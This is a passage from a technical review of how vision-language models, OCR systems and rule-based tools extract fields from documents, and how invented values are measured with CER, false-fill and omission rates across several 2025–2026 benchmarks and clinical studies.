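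Some systems skip the transcript and give a model the page image and the schema. The model writes the fields directly, which leaves no text to check them against. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such models using separately prepared and corrected transcripts, and counted a value as faithful if it occurred in the transcript. The models' errors included an address that was nowhere on the page and a tax amount of 4.32 instead of 2.32. Checking values against a transcript can catch both errors, but it cannot distinguish an invented value from a misread digit.

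### From image to characters

Conventional recognisers such as Tesseract and Kraken first find the lines of text. A neural network then moves along each line, estimating the probability of each character in a fixed alphabet for every narrow slice of the image. The program merges neighbouring slices that show the same character. The width of the line therefore limits how much text the recogniser can return, and it cannot return a character outside its alphabet.

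In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the page into a series of visual tokens, and a language model writes the transcript from them. Copying from the document still competes with recall from training, and the document is now an image that may be hard to read.

The less detail the visual tokens carry, the more the model relies on which words are likely. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses a page into relatively few visual tokens. They replaced words on English pages with absurd ones of similar shape. The model read "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast". The replacements lowered precision from 88.0% to 76.8% in the most compressed of three modes, but only from 97.9% to 97.3% in the least compressed.

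On pages of random letters, precision fell to 19.8% in the most compressed mode and 61.7% in the least compressed. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional recogniser, reached 89.5%, only 4.9 points below its result on normal text. But MinerU, another conventional multi-stage system, scored under 10% because its first stage treated the whole page as a single block.

### Altered letters in Greek and Arabic

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the character error rate (CER):

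CER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of wrong characters, *D* is the number missing, *I* is the number added, and *N* is the length of the correct text in characters. The word error rate uses the same formula but counts words. Both rates can exceed 100% because added text counts as an error.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five open vision-language models with Kraken and Tesseract on 90 pages of Ancient Greek and 3,197 lines of Arabic, all from printed books. The researchers also typeset Greek and Arabic texts with deliberate alterations. The altered text was fully legible and counted as the correct answer, so restoring the original wording was an error. The mildest changes swapped two neighbouring letters in 5% of the words. The heaviest shuffled all the letters of a sentence across its words, keeping only the word lengths.

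The table gives the median CER on the real scans and the median rise, in percentage points, from unaltered text to the heaviest shuffling:

| System | Greek scans | Arabic scans | Rise, Greek | Rise, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Tesseract | 7.5% | 24.6% | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1% | 15.4% | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | 20.8% | 12.6 | 23.6 |
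| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | 17.6% | 42.5 | 26.2 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4% | 10.5% | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | 11.3% | 16.9 | 10.6 |

On the real scans, training mattered more than the type of system. Kraken was trained on similar books, while Tesseract was trained mainly on synthetic or modern print and did worse than most of the models. When letters were shuffled, every model's output differed more from the page than either recogniser's. Changing the order of intact words had little effect, at most 1.7 points, so the models' learned language patterns seem to affect mostly the spelling of single words.

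A higher CER could come from restoring real words or from misreading strange letter sequences. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) examined the errors themselves. They scrambled the letters of some words on 500 English pages, turning "standard" into "sdanartd", for example. In 58.6% of olmOCR's errors on scrambled words, the output was the original word. The share was 27.4% for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for Tesseract and docTR, another conventional recogniser. It was also zero for Gemini 3 Flash, so this kind of error is not inevitable in a generative model.

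These are shares of errors. olmOCR misread only 4.8% of the scrambled words, so it restored about 3% of them. The scrambling did more damage to the unaltered words on the page, where olmOCR's error rate rose from 0.4% to 3.8%.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also measured how much each token *t* in a transcript depended on the image:

gain(*t*) = log *p*(*t* | image, prompt) − log *p*(*t* | prompt)

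If the gain is near zero, the model would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page. When olmOCR replaced a printed Greek word with a different one, the gain was lower than for its small misreadings, such as a wrong accent. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain was higher for replaced words than for small misreadings. A wrong but real word can therefore come from misreading the page as well as from a guess that ignores it.

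Three kinds of error occurred only in the models' output: the same word repeated five or more times, stray formatting code, and Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines. These errors were rare but could be very large. LightOnOCR-1B repeated words on 49 Arabic lines, which had an average character error rate of 6,894%. A program can easily find errors like these, but a plausible wrong name is much harder to detect.

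### What a low error rate can hide

CER gives every character the same weight. A recogniser that reads the operator's name in the sample report as "R. 5ou5a" makes two character errors, while a model that writes "R. Souza" makes only one but gives a different doctor's name.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, examined this problem in 175 pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. The pages are mostly typewritten and survive as poor black-and-white microfilm scans. Researchers use the archive to investigate human rights abuses, so a wrong name can do real harm. Four of the 17 systems they tested had these error rates:

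| System | Median CER | Mean CER | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | 1.7% | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| Surya-OCR (vision-language) | 4.0% | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| docTR (conventional) | 5.7% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Tesseract (conventional) | 11.9% | 20.9% | 29.6% |

Qwen was by far the best on a typical page, but it failed so badly on a few pages that its mean CER was higher than docTR's. Some models left out large parts of a page or kept repeating tokens after reaching a row of dots, and these failures show up as a high CER.

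Gardella and colleagues compared the transcripts with the images to find errors that CER does not show. They counted plausible text as a hallucination if it contradicted the image or had no visual evidence. They treated mistaking an "e" for a "c" on a damaged page as an ordinary recognition error. Models added people to lists of names, even where the print was clear. They also replaced names with other names and countries with other countries, mostly in legible passages. Some models corrected the typist's spelling inconsistently. Qwen corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but kept the misspelling "permamentes".

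The study shows that these errors occur in otherwise accurate transcripts, but it does not count them. On a page of 2,000 characters, an invented ten-letter name adds half a percentage point to the CER. A transcript could therefore match Qwen's median of 1.7% and still contain three such names.

### Marking what is illegible

The prompt for the Uruguayan pages included instructions not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. In a region with no recoverable text, most of the models shown wrote plausible words anyway. The words differed from model to model, which suggests they did not come from the image.

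*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a benchmark for models that read the page themselves. It has 400 test items based on identity cards, receipts and similar documents, with parts of the answers blurred or covered. A model must copy the clear characters, identify those that are damaged but still readable, and leave a space for any that are unreadable. In one example, the "ti" in "Beautiful" is completely covered, and the correct output has a gap there, although most people could guess the word. This rule makes sense for an identity number, where the other digits give no clue to the missing one.

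The benchmark scores how similar the model's answer is to the correct one, from 0 to 100. On unclear characters, GPT-4o scored 36.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33.7. He, Zhang and colleagues then trained a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters, first on worked examples and then with rewards for handling each class of character correctly. It scored 61.3, compared with 44.2 when they rewarded only the clear characters. A model can apparently learn to leave gaps if its training rewards them. The trained model had an advantage, since some of its training images came from the same receipt collection as the test.

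The scores do not measure how often a model invents values. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters, at 22.8, than on unclear ones, most likely because it had trouble with the unusual answer format, which would also have lowered its score on unclear text. A later result supports this explanation. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) tested four general methods of training a model against hallucination, and all four lowered its accuracy on KIE-HVQA, from 43.5% to between 27.8% and 31.6%. The paper attributes part of the drop to the benchmark's long, complicated prompts. Whatever the cause, none of the four methods taught the model to handle illegible text.

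The commercial models in the KIE-HVQA test are now old, but newer ones still do worse on poor images. In *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.2 out of 100 on clean pages and 61.6 on recaptured images of the same pages. The score combines text, formulas and tables, and does not separate invented content from other errors.

### Garbled errors and fluent errors

Vision-language models often get far more of the page right. At the median word error rates on the Uruguayan documents, a page of 300 words would have about 15 errors with Qwen and 75 with docTR. On clean Korean pages, Lee, Ak and colleagues measured a word error rate of 40.1% for Tesseract and 4.0% for olmOCR. Vision-language models can also use context to read text that is hard to make out from its shape alone. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) trained a model to do this with blurred text from videos, and it outperformed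 much larger models on text of 20 pixels or less. Context helps most when only one reading makes sense, so it is of little use for a blurred FFR, where many values are plausible.

The case for conventional recognisers is that their errors are easier to see. "5ou5a" fails a simple rule that names contain no digits, while "Souza" passes it and looks right to a human reader. The difference is one of degree, because conventional recognisers also misread words as real words. In the Arabic books, 44.5% of the models' misreadings were real words, compared with 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken.

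The difference largely disappears with numbers. If either kind of system reads 0.89 as 0.39, the result is still a valid FFR, just as the Xerox scanner's false digits were well-formed. Conventional recognisers may still have an advantage with codes, because they rely less on what usually comes next. Lee, Ak and colleagues extracted product codes such as B0CNSR37BD from 150 real documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved an F1 of 96.1% using text from docTR and 86.4% using text from Tesseract, while five small models that read the page images directly scored between 35.3% and 93.8%. Claude is much stronger than those five models, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to the method of reading alone.

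Garbled text causes problems too, because a regular expression may fail to match a garbled value, and a search of the archive for a victim's name will miss a garbled mention. Garbled output is safer when a program or a person catches the damaged values and someone then checks the page. Without those checks, it replaces false values with omissions, and the more accurate model may do less harm overall.

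Telling a model not to correct what it sees helps a little. Such an instruction cut the extra word errors that scrambling caused in Qwen3-VL-4B from 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points, but raised the word error rate on unaltered pages from 0.3% to 0.7%.

### Recognisers with a language component

Language patterns also influence conventional recognisers to some extent. The networks in Kraken and Tesseract process each line as a sequence, so neighbouring letters affect how they read an unclear one. Tesseract can also use word lists. This may be why both did somewhat worse on the shuffled Greek and Arabic.

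Such a recogniser could read a smudged "Sousa" as "Souza" because the second spelling was more common in its training text. This borderline case is closer to a misreading than to an invention, because the marks on the page account for nearly all of the word. A recogniser that labels slices of a line might turn a few specks into letters, but it has little scope to add a whole name to a list.

A language model that corrects the recogniser's output removes that limit. Karamolegkou and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B correct the transcripts of all seven systems without giving it the page images. In Greek, this significantly improved four systems' transcripts and lowered Tesseract's median CER by 0.9 points, but in Arabic it made six systems' transcripts significantly worse. Without the page, a corrector can only replace a garbled name with a likely one, so a system with this step is generative even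 if Tesseract reads the page. Keeping the uncorrected transcript at least allows a later check to identify the words the corrector changed.

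## How invention is measured

To test an extraction tool, researchers need an answer key that gives the correct value, or null, for every field in every test document. Comparing the tool's answers with the key sorts the fields into five groups:

| Correct answer | Tool returns the correct value | Tool returns another value | Tool returns null |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | correct value (*C*) | wrong value (*W*) | omission (*O*) |
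| Null | cannot occur | false fill (*F*) | correct null (*N*) |

Each letter stands for the number of fields in that group. Three rates follow, each with a different denominator:

false-fill rate = *F* / (*F* + *N*)

omission rate = *O* / (*C* + *W* + *O*)

unsupported share = *U* / (*C* + *W* + *F*)

The false-fill rate is a share of the fields that should be null, and the omission rate is a share of the fields that have a value. The unsupported share is the proportion of returned values that the tool invented, meaning that nothing in the document supports them. *U* is the number of these invented values and does not include misplaced ones. It cannot be calculated from the answer key alone, so someone has to compare each wrong value and each false fill with the document.

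### Two tools with the same accuracy and F1

Suppose a hospital tests two tools on 100 reports with ten fields each. Of the 1,000 fields, 850 are blank. One tool is a cautious set of copy-only rules and the other is a language model, with these made-up results:

| | Rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 104 | 132 |
| Wrong values | 2 | 16 |
| Omissions | 44 | 2 |
| False fills | 4 | 32 |
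| Correct nulls | 846 | 818 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| F1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| False-fill rate | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Omission rate | 29.3% | 1.3% |
| Unsupported share | 0% | 15.0% |

The language model returned 180 values, of which 48 were wrong values or false fills. The last row assumes that a reader checked those 48 and found no support for 27 of them. The rules' six errors are all misplacements.

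The language model fills eight times as many blank fields as the rules do, yet neither accuracy nor F1 separates the two tools. Accuracy counts every error once, and both tools made 50. Written in terms of the five groups, F1 is

F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + 2*W* + *F* + *O*).

F1 gives *F* and *O* the same weight, so many omissions and few false fills can produce the same score as the reverse. F1 also leaves out *N*, so the model's 32 false fills lower its score by the same amount whether the documents had 40 blank fields or 40,000.

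Precision differs between the tools here, at 94.5% for the rules and 73.3% for the model, but it depends on how many fields are blank. If the model kept the same error rates on 1,000 fields with only 150 blank, its precision would rise to about 89%. Its false-fill rate would still be 3.8%, which makes that rate easier to apply to other document collections.

Which tool is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. If a wrong value or a false fill counts as much as *k* omissions, the weighted error total is 44 + 6*k* for the rules and 2 + 48*k* for the model. The totals are equal at *k* = 1, but at *k* = 10 they are 104 for the rules and 482 for the model.

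### How three benchmarks score a blank field

A benchmark can measure false fills only if some of its fields are blank. The Structured Output Benchmark has no blank fields, so it cannot measure false fills. Three collections published in 2026, including two benchmarks both named ExtractBench, contain blank fields or unanswerable questions.

Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI published the first ExtractBench in February, with 35 PDF documents and five schemas. Their scoring method distinguishes between a value, an explicit null and a missing key. It labels false fills, which they call hallucinations, and omissions, where the key is missing although the document has a value. These labels would be enough to calculate both error rates, but the published results give only the share of outputs that were valid JSON and the share of fields that passed.

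Six models from late 2025 passed 844 of 18,516 field tests, or 4.6%. Most failures came from unreadable outputs, which fail on every field. A single 369-field schema for company financial reports, for which no model returned valid JSON, accounted for 15,498 of the 17,672 failures. The two Claude models also failed every field of ten loan agreements because Anthropic's service rejected the files as too long. The pass rate is therefore almost no evidence of how often the models invented values. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to invent values, since it asked for "all the required information" and did not mention null.

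Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex, a company that sells extraction software, released the second ExtractBench in July. Its method counts every single-valued field, blank or not, towards both precision and recall, so F1 equals accuracy for those fields. Both tools in the hospital example would score 95%.

Lists of records are scored differently, because extra records lower only precision and missing ones lower only recall. On documents of more than 50 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had 83.7% precision and 26.5% recall, so its main error was leaving records out.

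Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic error on dense forms, but they do not report a separate rate for it. In one of their examples, a health insurer's payment statement gives a status for each claim but not for the individual services. The extraction product Datalab wrongly copied "APPROVES" and "DENIES" from the claims into the services' blank status fields.

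The third benchmark, from November, comes closest to reporting the rates defined above, although its questions are about products in Chinese shopping livestreams. In *EviBench*, Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 3,182 questions, using product images, video, speech and text. They removed some of the sources and edited others to contradict each other. Of the questions, 2,514 had an answer. For the other 668, the remaining evidence was insufficient or contradictory, so the model had to leave the value empty.

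They report how often a model abstains when it should, as a share of the 668, and how often it abstains needlessly, as a share of the 2,514. The first column below is the complement of their first rate and resembles a false-fill rate, while the second resembles an omission rate:

| Model | Failed to abstain | Abstained needlessly | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
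| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 22.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 84.1% | 26.2% | 32.3% |

The last column gives the hallucination rate, which combines three errors as a share of all valid outputs: answering or giving a value when the model should abstain, citing a source it did not receive, and giving a wrong value. GPT-5.5 failed to abstain on only about 20 questions, so most of its "hallucinations" must be wrong values or false citations. Qwen failed to abstain on about 560 questions, but dividing by more than 3,000 outputs makes this look much less serious. Gemini has a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.5 but is worse at both decisions about when to abstain.

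The three benchmarks also differ in how they treat an output that a program cannot read:

| Benchmark | Value where null is correct | Unreadable output | Main published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson and colleagues | "hallucination" | fails every field | share of valid outputs, share of fields passed |
| Zhang and colleagues | lowers precision and recall | scores zero | F1 |
| Shan and colleagues | one of three "hallucinations" | left out of the hallucination rate | hallucination rate, two abstention rates |

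### Scoring the location of a value

Zhang and colleagues also scored grounding, meaning whether a system could show where each value came from. At the page level, a system gets credit if the value is correct and it names the right page. At the word level, it must also draw a box around the words, which has to match a reference box closely enough:

area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers ≥ 0.5

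The scores are F1 values in percent:

| System | Page level | Word level |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 84.9 | 46.4 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 71.7 | 43.3 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic | 66.1 | 44.1 |
| LlamaExtract Cost-Effective | 64.2 | 40.4 |
| Extend Max Context | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Datalab | 48.5 | 2.0 |
| Eight other systems | 0 | 0 |

LlamaExtract is LlamaIndex's product, and its most expensive version ranks first on both grounding scores and on the accuracy of the values. An independent test would be stronger evidence for that ranking. The eight systems that scored zero on grounding are general-purpose models, extraction models and coding agents. Their default output contains no locations, so their zeros do not measure how well they could cite a source if asked.

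A low grounding score does not necessarily mean a high rate of invention, because a correct value with a badly drawn box scores zero at the word level, just as an invented value does. The gap between 84.9 and 46.4 means that the best system often found the right page but did not mark the right words closely enough, so a person checking its output would still have to search the page.

### High recall in a hydropower study

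Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, argue that near-perfect recall can be a sign of hallucination. They gave seven open models 209 passages from American hydropower licences and asked for 17 fields, such as the dam's name and the minimum water flow. In some runs the model then checked its own answers and rejected those it considered unsupported. For comparison, they also tested a conventional tool that combined the language-processing library spaCy with hand-written rules. These are some of the results:

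| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B, after a lenient check | 3.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 14B, no check | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 14B, after a strict check | 47.1% | 100% |
| Llama 70B, no check | 58.6% | 87.5% |
| spaCy and rules | 41.9% | 79.5% |

By the definitions above, recall is *C* / (*C* + *W* + *O*). The formula does not include false fills, so they do not affect recall. A tool that finds every value has a recall of 100%, even if it also fills every blank field. The evidence against Qwen 0.6B is its low precision, about 28 wrong values for each correct one. Llama 70B had both higher recall and higher precision than the rules, which suggests that high recall is not in itself a warning sign.

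The argument is stronger if wrong values do not count against recall, so that recall is *C* / (*C* + *O*). Any model that never returns null then has 100% recall if it finds at least one correct value. In the hospital example, the language model's recall would rise from 88.0% to 98.5%. Yoon and colleagues do not say how they counted wrong values.

Neither formula explains why Qwen 14B's recall rose from 49.0% to 100% after the strict check rejected 91.2% of its values. A check that only removes values cannot recover any that the model missed, so the set of fields in the calculation must have changed. The perfect recall scores after checking may therefore come from the scoring method and not from the models.

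Two fields, the mean and peak annual flow, had an F1 of zero for every model. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, because the licences consistently lacked these values. But if every correct answer is null, *C* is zero, so a tool with one false fill gets the same F1 as a tool with 200. A false-fill rate would distinguish them.

The answer key adds further uncertainty because GPT-4o mini wrote it. If GPT-4o mini missed a value and another model found it, the scoring would count the correct answer as a false fill.

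### Comparing copy-only tools with language models

A tagger and a language model can both find the right date and still receive different scores. If the tagger returns "3 May 26", the exact words of the sample report, and the model returns 2026-05-03, the one that doesn't match the answer key's format is marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues convert common date formats before comparing answers, but their rules do not treat the text "1,000" as equal to the number 1000, so a regular expression that returns its match unchanged would be marked wrong there.

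One remedy is to pass every tool's output through the same conversion program and report the scores before and after. The first score shows whether the tool found the right words, and the second shows whether the database would receive the right value. Inferred fields, such as whether the narrowing restricts flow, need a separate score because no span of the sample report contains the answer. Every tool also needs the same transcript of any scanned page. Otherwise the comparison partly measures text recognition errors.

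Many older tests of taggers cannot produce a false-fill rate. Schmidt and colleagues explain that a tagger working on running text could mark a great many combinations of words, so it is hard to say how many it correctly left unmarked. A schema solves this problem because each blank field can be counted.

More recent studies in the review score each word separately, which gives partial credit. A tagger that marks "anterior descending artery" but misses "Left" gets three of the four words right, while a test that scores only whole items would count the same answer as wrong. A language model that returns the abbreviation "LAD" gets no credit under either method, although a cardiologist would accept it. Of the 117 publications in the review, 99 did not report the basic counts of right and wrong answers, so readers cannot calculate other rates from the published numbers.

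Measuring invention also requires deciding whether two answers match. Zhang and colleagues use fixed rules, which are consistent but reject harmless differences in wording. Ferguson and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge names and free text. A model can allow for such differences, but it might also accept a plausible answer with an important detail changed. A judge given only the answer and the key cannot distinguish an invented value from a misplaced one.

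Human judges can read the document, but they disagree too, as the two tax-law experts did in Piccioli and colleagues' study. A model's draft can also influence them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote EviBench's questions and proposed the answers, and human reviewers left 93.7% of the examples unchanged. The same two models then ranked first and second at choosing the correct answer. They may simply be the best models, but reviewers who start from a model's draft may also adopt its interpretation of an ambiguous case.

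Zhang and colleagues' answer key for real documents carries a similar risk. If all the extraction systems they consulted agreed on a value, that value became the proposed correct answer, so an error that every system made could enter the key. In a fairer procedure, people would check disputed values against the document without knowing which tool returned them.

### What zero inventions in a test proves

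Suppose a tool processes *n* blank fields and fills none of them. Its true false-fill rate *p* may still be above zero. If the fields are independent, the probability of seeing no false fills is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 40 blank fields and no false fills, the bound is about 7.5%, and with 300 it is 1%. Usman's interval gives a slightly higher limit for 40 trials because it allows for error in both directions.

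*n* has to match the rate's denominator. If the hospital's language model had made no false fills, *n* would be 850, not 1,000, and the bound would be 0.35%. For the unsupported share, *n* is the number of returned values.

Fields from the same document are often not independent. For example, a misleading heading could cause a model to fill every blank field in one report and none in the next. It is therefore safest to count documents rather than fields. For the hospital's 100 reports, this gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of reports with at least one false fill. Repeating a test on the same document adds little information, and none if the tool always gives the same output for the same document.

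The bound is also valid only if the checker notices every error. If the checker catches only 80% of false fills, the bound rises to 3 / (0.8*n*), or 1.25% for 300 fields. The bound applies only to documents like those in the test.

Small tests are even less informative when they compare two tools. Suppose each tool processes 40 blank fields, and one makes three false fills and the other makes none. If the tools were equally reliable and made three errors between them, all three errors would come from the same tool about 24% of the time.

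The 3/*n* bound applies to copy-only tools as well, because they can still make false fills by misplacement.

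## What direct comparisons have found

Few studies test rules and language models on the same documents, and those that do rarely report a false-fill rate. Morgado and colleagues' April 2026 study of Portuguese angiography reports gives enough figures to calculate one. Their regular expression, which can only copy text from the report, filled slightly more of the fields that should have been blank than the best language models.

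### False fills in coronary reports

Fifteen cardiologists at a Lisbon hospital wrote the 1,342 reports, and cardiology residents entered the measurements by hand to make the answer key. Of the 13,420 fields, 1,820 have a value and 11,600 (86.4%) are blank. Patient data had to stay inside the hospital, so the researchers tested only models small enough to run there. They compared these models with a regular expression written for the reports' usual structure and vocabulary.

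The prompt contained a template with all ten fields set to null, and an instruction to leave a field null if the report had no value for it. The figures below are for the zero-shot version of the prompt, which has no worked examples.

Morgado and colleagues scored each tool in two steps. The first, detection, asks only whether the tool returned a number for a field that has one. The second asks whether that number is exactly right. For detection, the regular expression had a precision of 0.832 and a recall of 0.727, which is enough to work out its false fills:

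measured fields in which it returned a number = 0.727 × 1,820 ≈ 1,323

all fields in which it returned a number = 1,323 / 0.832 ≈ 1,590

false fills ≈ 1,590 − 1,323 = 267

Llama 3 8B had a precision of 0.872 and a recall of 0.885, which gives about 236 false fills. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the published rates in the same way. The study does not include these counts, and rounding could shift each by two or three.

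| Tool | Precision | Recall | False fills | Omissions | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | 83.2% | 72.7% | 267 | 497 | 148 |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.2% | 88.5% | 236 | 209 | 95 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87.1% | 88.4% | 238 | 211 | 98 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.7% | 88.1% | 246 | 217 | 98 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 87.4% | 88.5% | 232 | 209 | 97 |

The regular expression filled 2.3% of the blank fields, and Llama filled 2.0%. That difference could be due to chance, but the difference in omissions is too large to be. Llama made fewer errors of every kind, so it performed better regardless of how a hospital weighs false measurements against missing ones.

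A regular expression cannot invent a number, so its 267 false fills must be either numbers from the report placed in the wrong field or correct values missing from the answer key. The four models have very similar counts despite differing in size and training, which suggests that many of their false fills share a cause, such as reports that are unclear about which artery a measurement belongs to. A fifth model, MedLlama, never returned output in the required format.

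### What constrained decoding changed

Morgado and colleagues ran the models again with constrained decoding, and then added a source check that discarded any number not found in the report. These false-fill counts are also derived from the published rates:

| Model | Unconstrained | Constrained | Constrained, after source check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 238 | 763 | 223 |
| Llama 3 8B | 236 | 282 | 273 |
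| Mistral 7B | 246 | 659 | 612 |
| MedGemma 4B | 232 | 835 | 737 |

With constraints, GPT-OSS filled about 6.6% of the blank fields. The check removed roughly 540 of the model's 763 false fills. Those numbers did not appear in the report, so they were almost certainly invented. The check also removed about 116 numbers from fields that did have a measurement, but only about six of these were correct.

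Mistral and MedGemma also made far more false fills with constraints, but most of theirs passed the check because the numbers occurred in the report. This suggests that the models put values from the report in the wrong fields. A source check could therefore fix most of the problem for one model but very little of it for the other two, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the rise in false fills.

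Without constraints, the same check barely changed the number of false fills from GPT-OSS, which was about 238 before the check and 239 after. Nearly all of these false values appeared in the report, so the check had little to remove. It also discarded about nine mostly correct numbers from fields with a measurement, and precision fell slightly. Morgado and colleagues explain that the model had corrected typing errors, returning 0.93 for ",93" and 0.75 for "0, 75", and the check could not find the corrected numbers in the text. One of their examples looks like a failed correction, since the model returned 0.099 for ",099" but the doctor more probably meant 0.99.

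The schema allowed null in every field, so the constraint did not force the models to invent anything. A list of field descriptions had also replaced the template full of nulls in the prompt. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues proved that constraints cannot make a correct answer less likely, but their proof applies only if the prompt stays the same. The experiment therefore does not show whether the blocked tokens or the new prompt caused the extra false fills.

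A small change to the prompt can greatly affect the number of false fills. In another test, Morgado and colleagues rearranged the template so that the two pressure indices sat together under each artery, and ran the models without constraints. Llama's false fills rose from about 236 to 477 and Mistral's from 246 to 790, while GPT-OSS's fell slightly to 226. MedGemma's fell to 101, but it then missed 44% of the measurements. Llama made fewer false fills than the regular expression with the first template, but nearly twice as many as the regular expression with the second.

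In the study's tables, some results for prompts with worked examples are identical to three decimal places for different models, which may be a copying error. The counts above do not use those results.

### Fields that favour rules

The Lisbon fields are all of one kind, a number attached to an artery. Tworek and colleagues compared rules and models on several kinds of field, using summaries of 1,679 children with allergies that three doctors at a Polish hospital had written. The table averages the results for the three doctors:

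| Field | Rules | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, to the month | over 95% | 83.3% | 45.8% |
| Sex | over 98% | 97.9% | 94.8% |
| Skin changes | 80.0% | 85.6% | about 70% |
| Drug names (a special score) | 84.3% | 85.8% | 60.9% |

The rules did best on age. All three doctors gave it within the first six words, so the rules searched only there. The doctors also used a notation rare outside medicine, in which "5 4/12" means five years and four months. A short pattern can parse this, but the models often dropped the months. When Tworek and colleagues rounded all the ages to whole years, Llama was right for 93% to 96% of the children, depending on the doctor, and Gemma for 88% to 97%.

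The models' average age errors were also larger. Gemma's reached 0.763 years (about nine months) on one doctor's notes, while the largest average error for the rules was 0.150 years (less than two months). Most of the models' wrong ages were normalisation errors, in which the model found the right passage but lost part of it.

The summaries usually do not state the child's sex outright, but Polish grammar shows it, as in "pacjent" for a male patient and "pacjentka" for a female one. Both words became "patient" in the English translation, and Llama's accuracy fell from about 98% to 94%. In one case, a model's output said that the text did not give the sex but still entered "F", "based on the common gender for a 13-year-old". The prompt called for "None" when information was missing, so this value was clearly invented.

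On drug names, only Llama beat the rules, by 1.5 points. The score averages two ratios: the length of the shorter list of drugs (the tool's or the correct one) divided by the length of the longer, and the share of the correct names that the tool found. If a child takes two drugs and a tool returns both plus an invented third, it scores (2/3 + 1)/2 = 0.83. A tool can therefore score high even when it invents drugs. The model's practical advantage was that it did not need a database of several thousand drug names.

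Tworek and colleagues conclude that the rules were also better on skin changes, but Llama did better on average in their own figures. One of the doctors used terms that were missing from the rules' dictionary, and adding them would fix that.

*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* found a similar division in documents about medical devices. Its rules searched for lists of key phrases, and the table shows how often each method agreed with human annotators:

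| Field | Key phrases | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Body part | 88% | 83% |
| Intended use | 69% | 70% |
| Conducted at several sites | 72% | 94% |
| Clinical testing | 50% | 82% |
| Software features | 37% | 76% |

Body parts have a few standard names, but documents can describe software features in many ways. The rules' lead on body parts is within the margin of error, while the model's lead on software features is far larger than the margin of error.

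Which tool is better depends on more than the type of value. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, GPT-4 found the age at diagnosis for every patient who had one in the notes, while the rules found it for only 73%, but GPT-4's precision was 11 points lower. The age at diagnosis can appear anywhere in a note, which may also contain other ages, whereas the current age in the Polish summaries was always in the same place. Rules seem to do well on fields with a predictable position, format or vocabulary, and a model's advantage grows as the wording becomes more varied.

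### How the errors differ

When the possible answers form a scale, errors also differ in size. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, extracted the degree of narrowing in each coronary artery from CT scan reports. Each answer was one of six categories, from 0% to 100% blocked, and a radiologist's reading of the same report served as the answer key.

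Their main measure was quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − *D*<sub>observed</sub> / *D*<sub>chance</sub>

*D*<sub>observed</sub> is the average squared distance, in categories, between the tool's answers and the radiologist's. *D*<sub>chance</sub> is the average squared distance expected if the tool gave each category equally often but at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Because the distance is squared, an error of three categories counts nine times as much as an error of one.

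| Tool | Kappa | Exact matches, of 1,067 arteries |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 0.946 | 966 (90.5%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.974 | 959 (89.9%) |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.963 | 951 (89.1%) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.957 | 948 (88.8%) |

Llama had a significantly higher kappa than the regular expressions, but the other two models did not. The regular expressions were exactly right slightly more often than any model, so their lower kappa must come from larger errors. In the study's main analysis, which covered ten more arteries, 103 of Llama's 110 errors were off by a single category.

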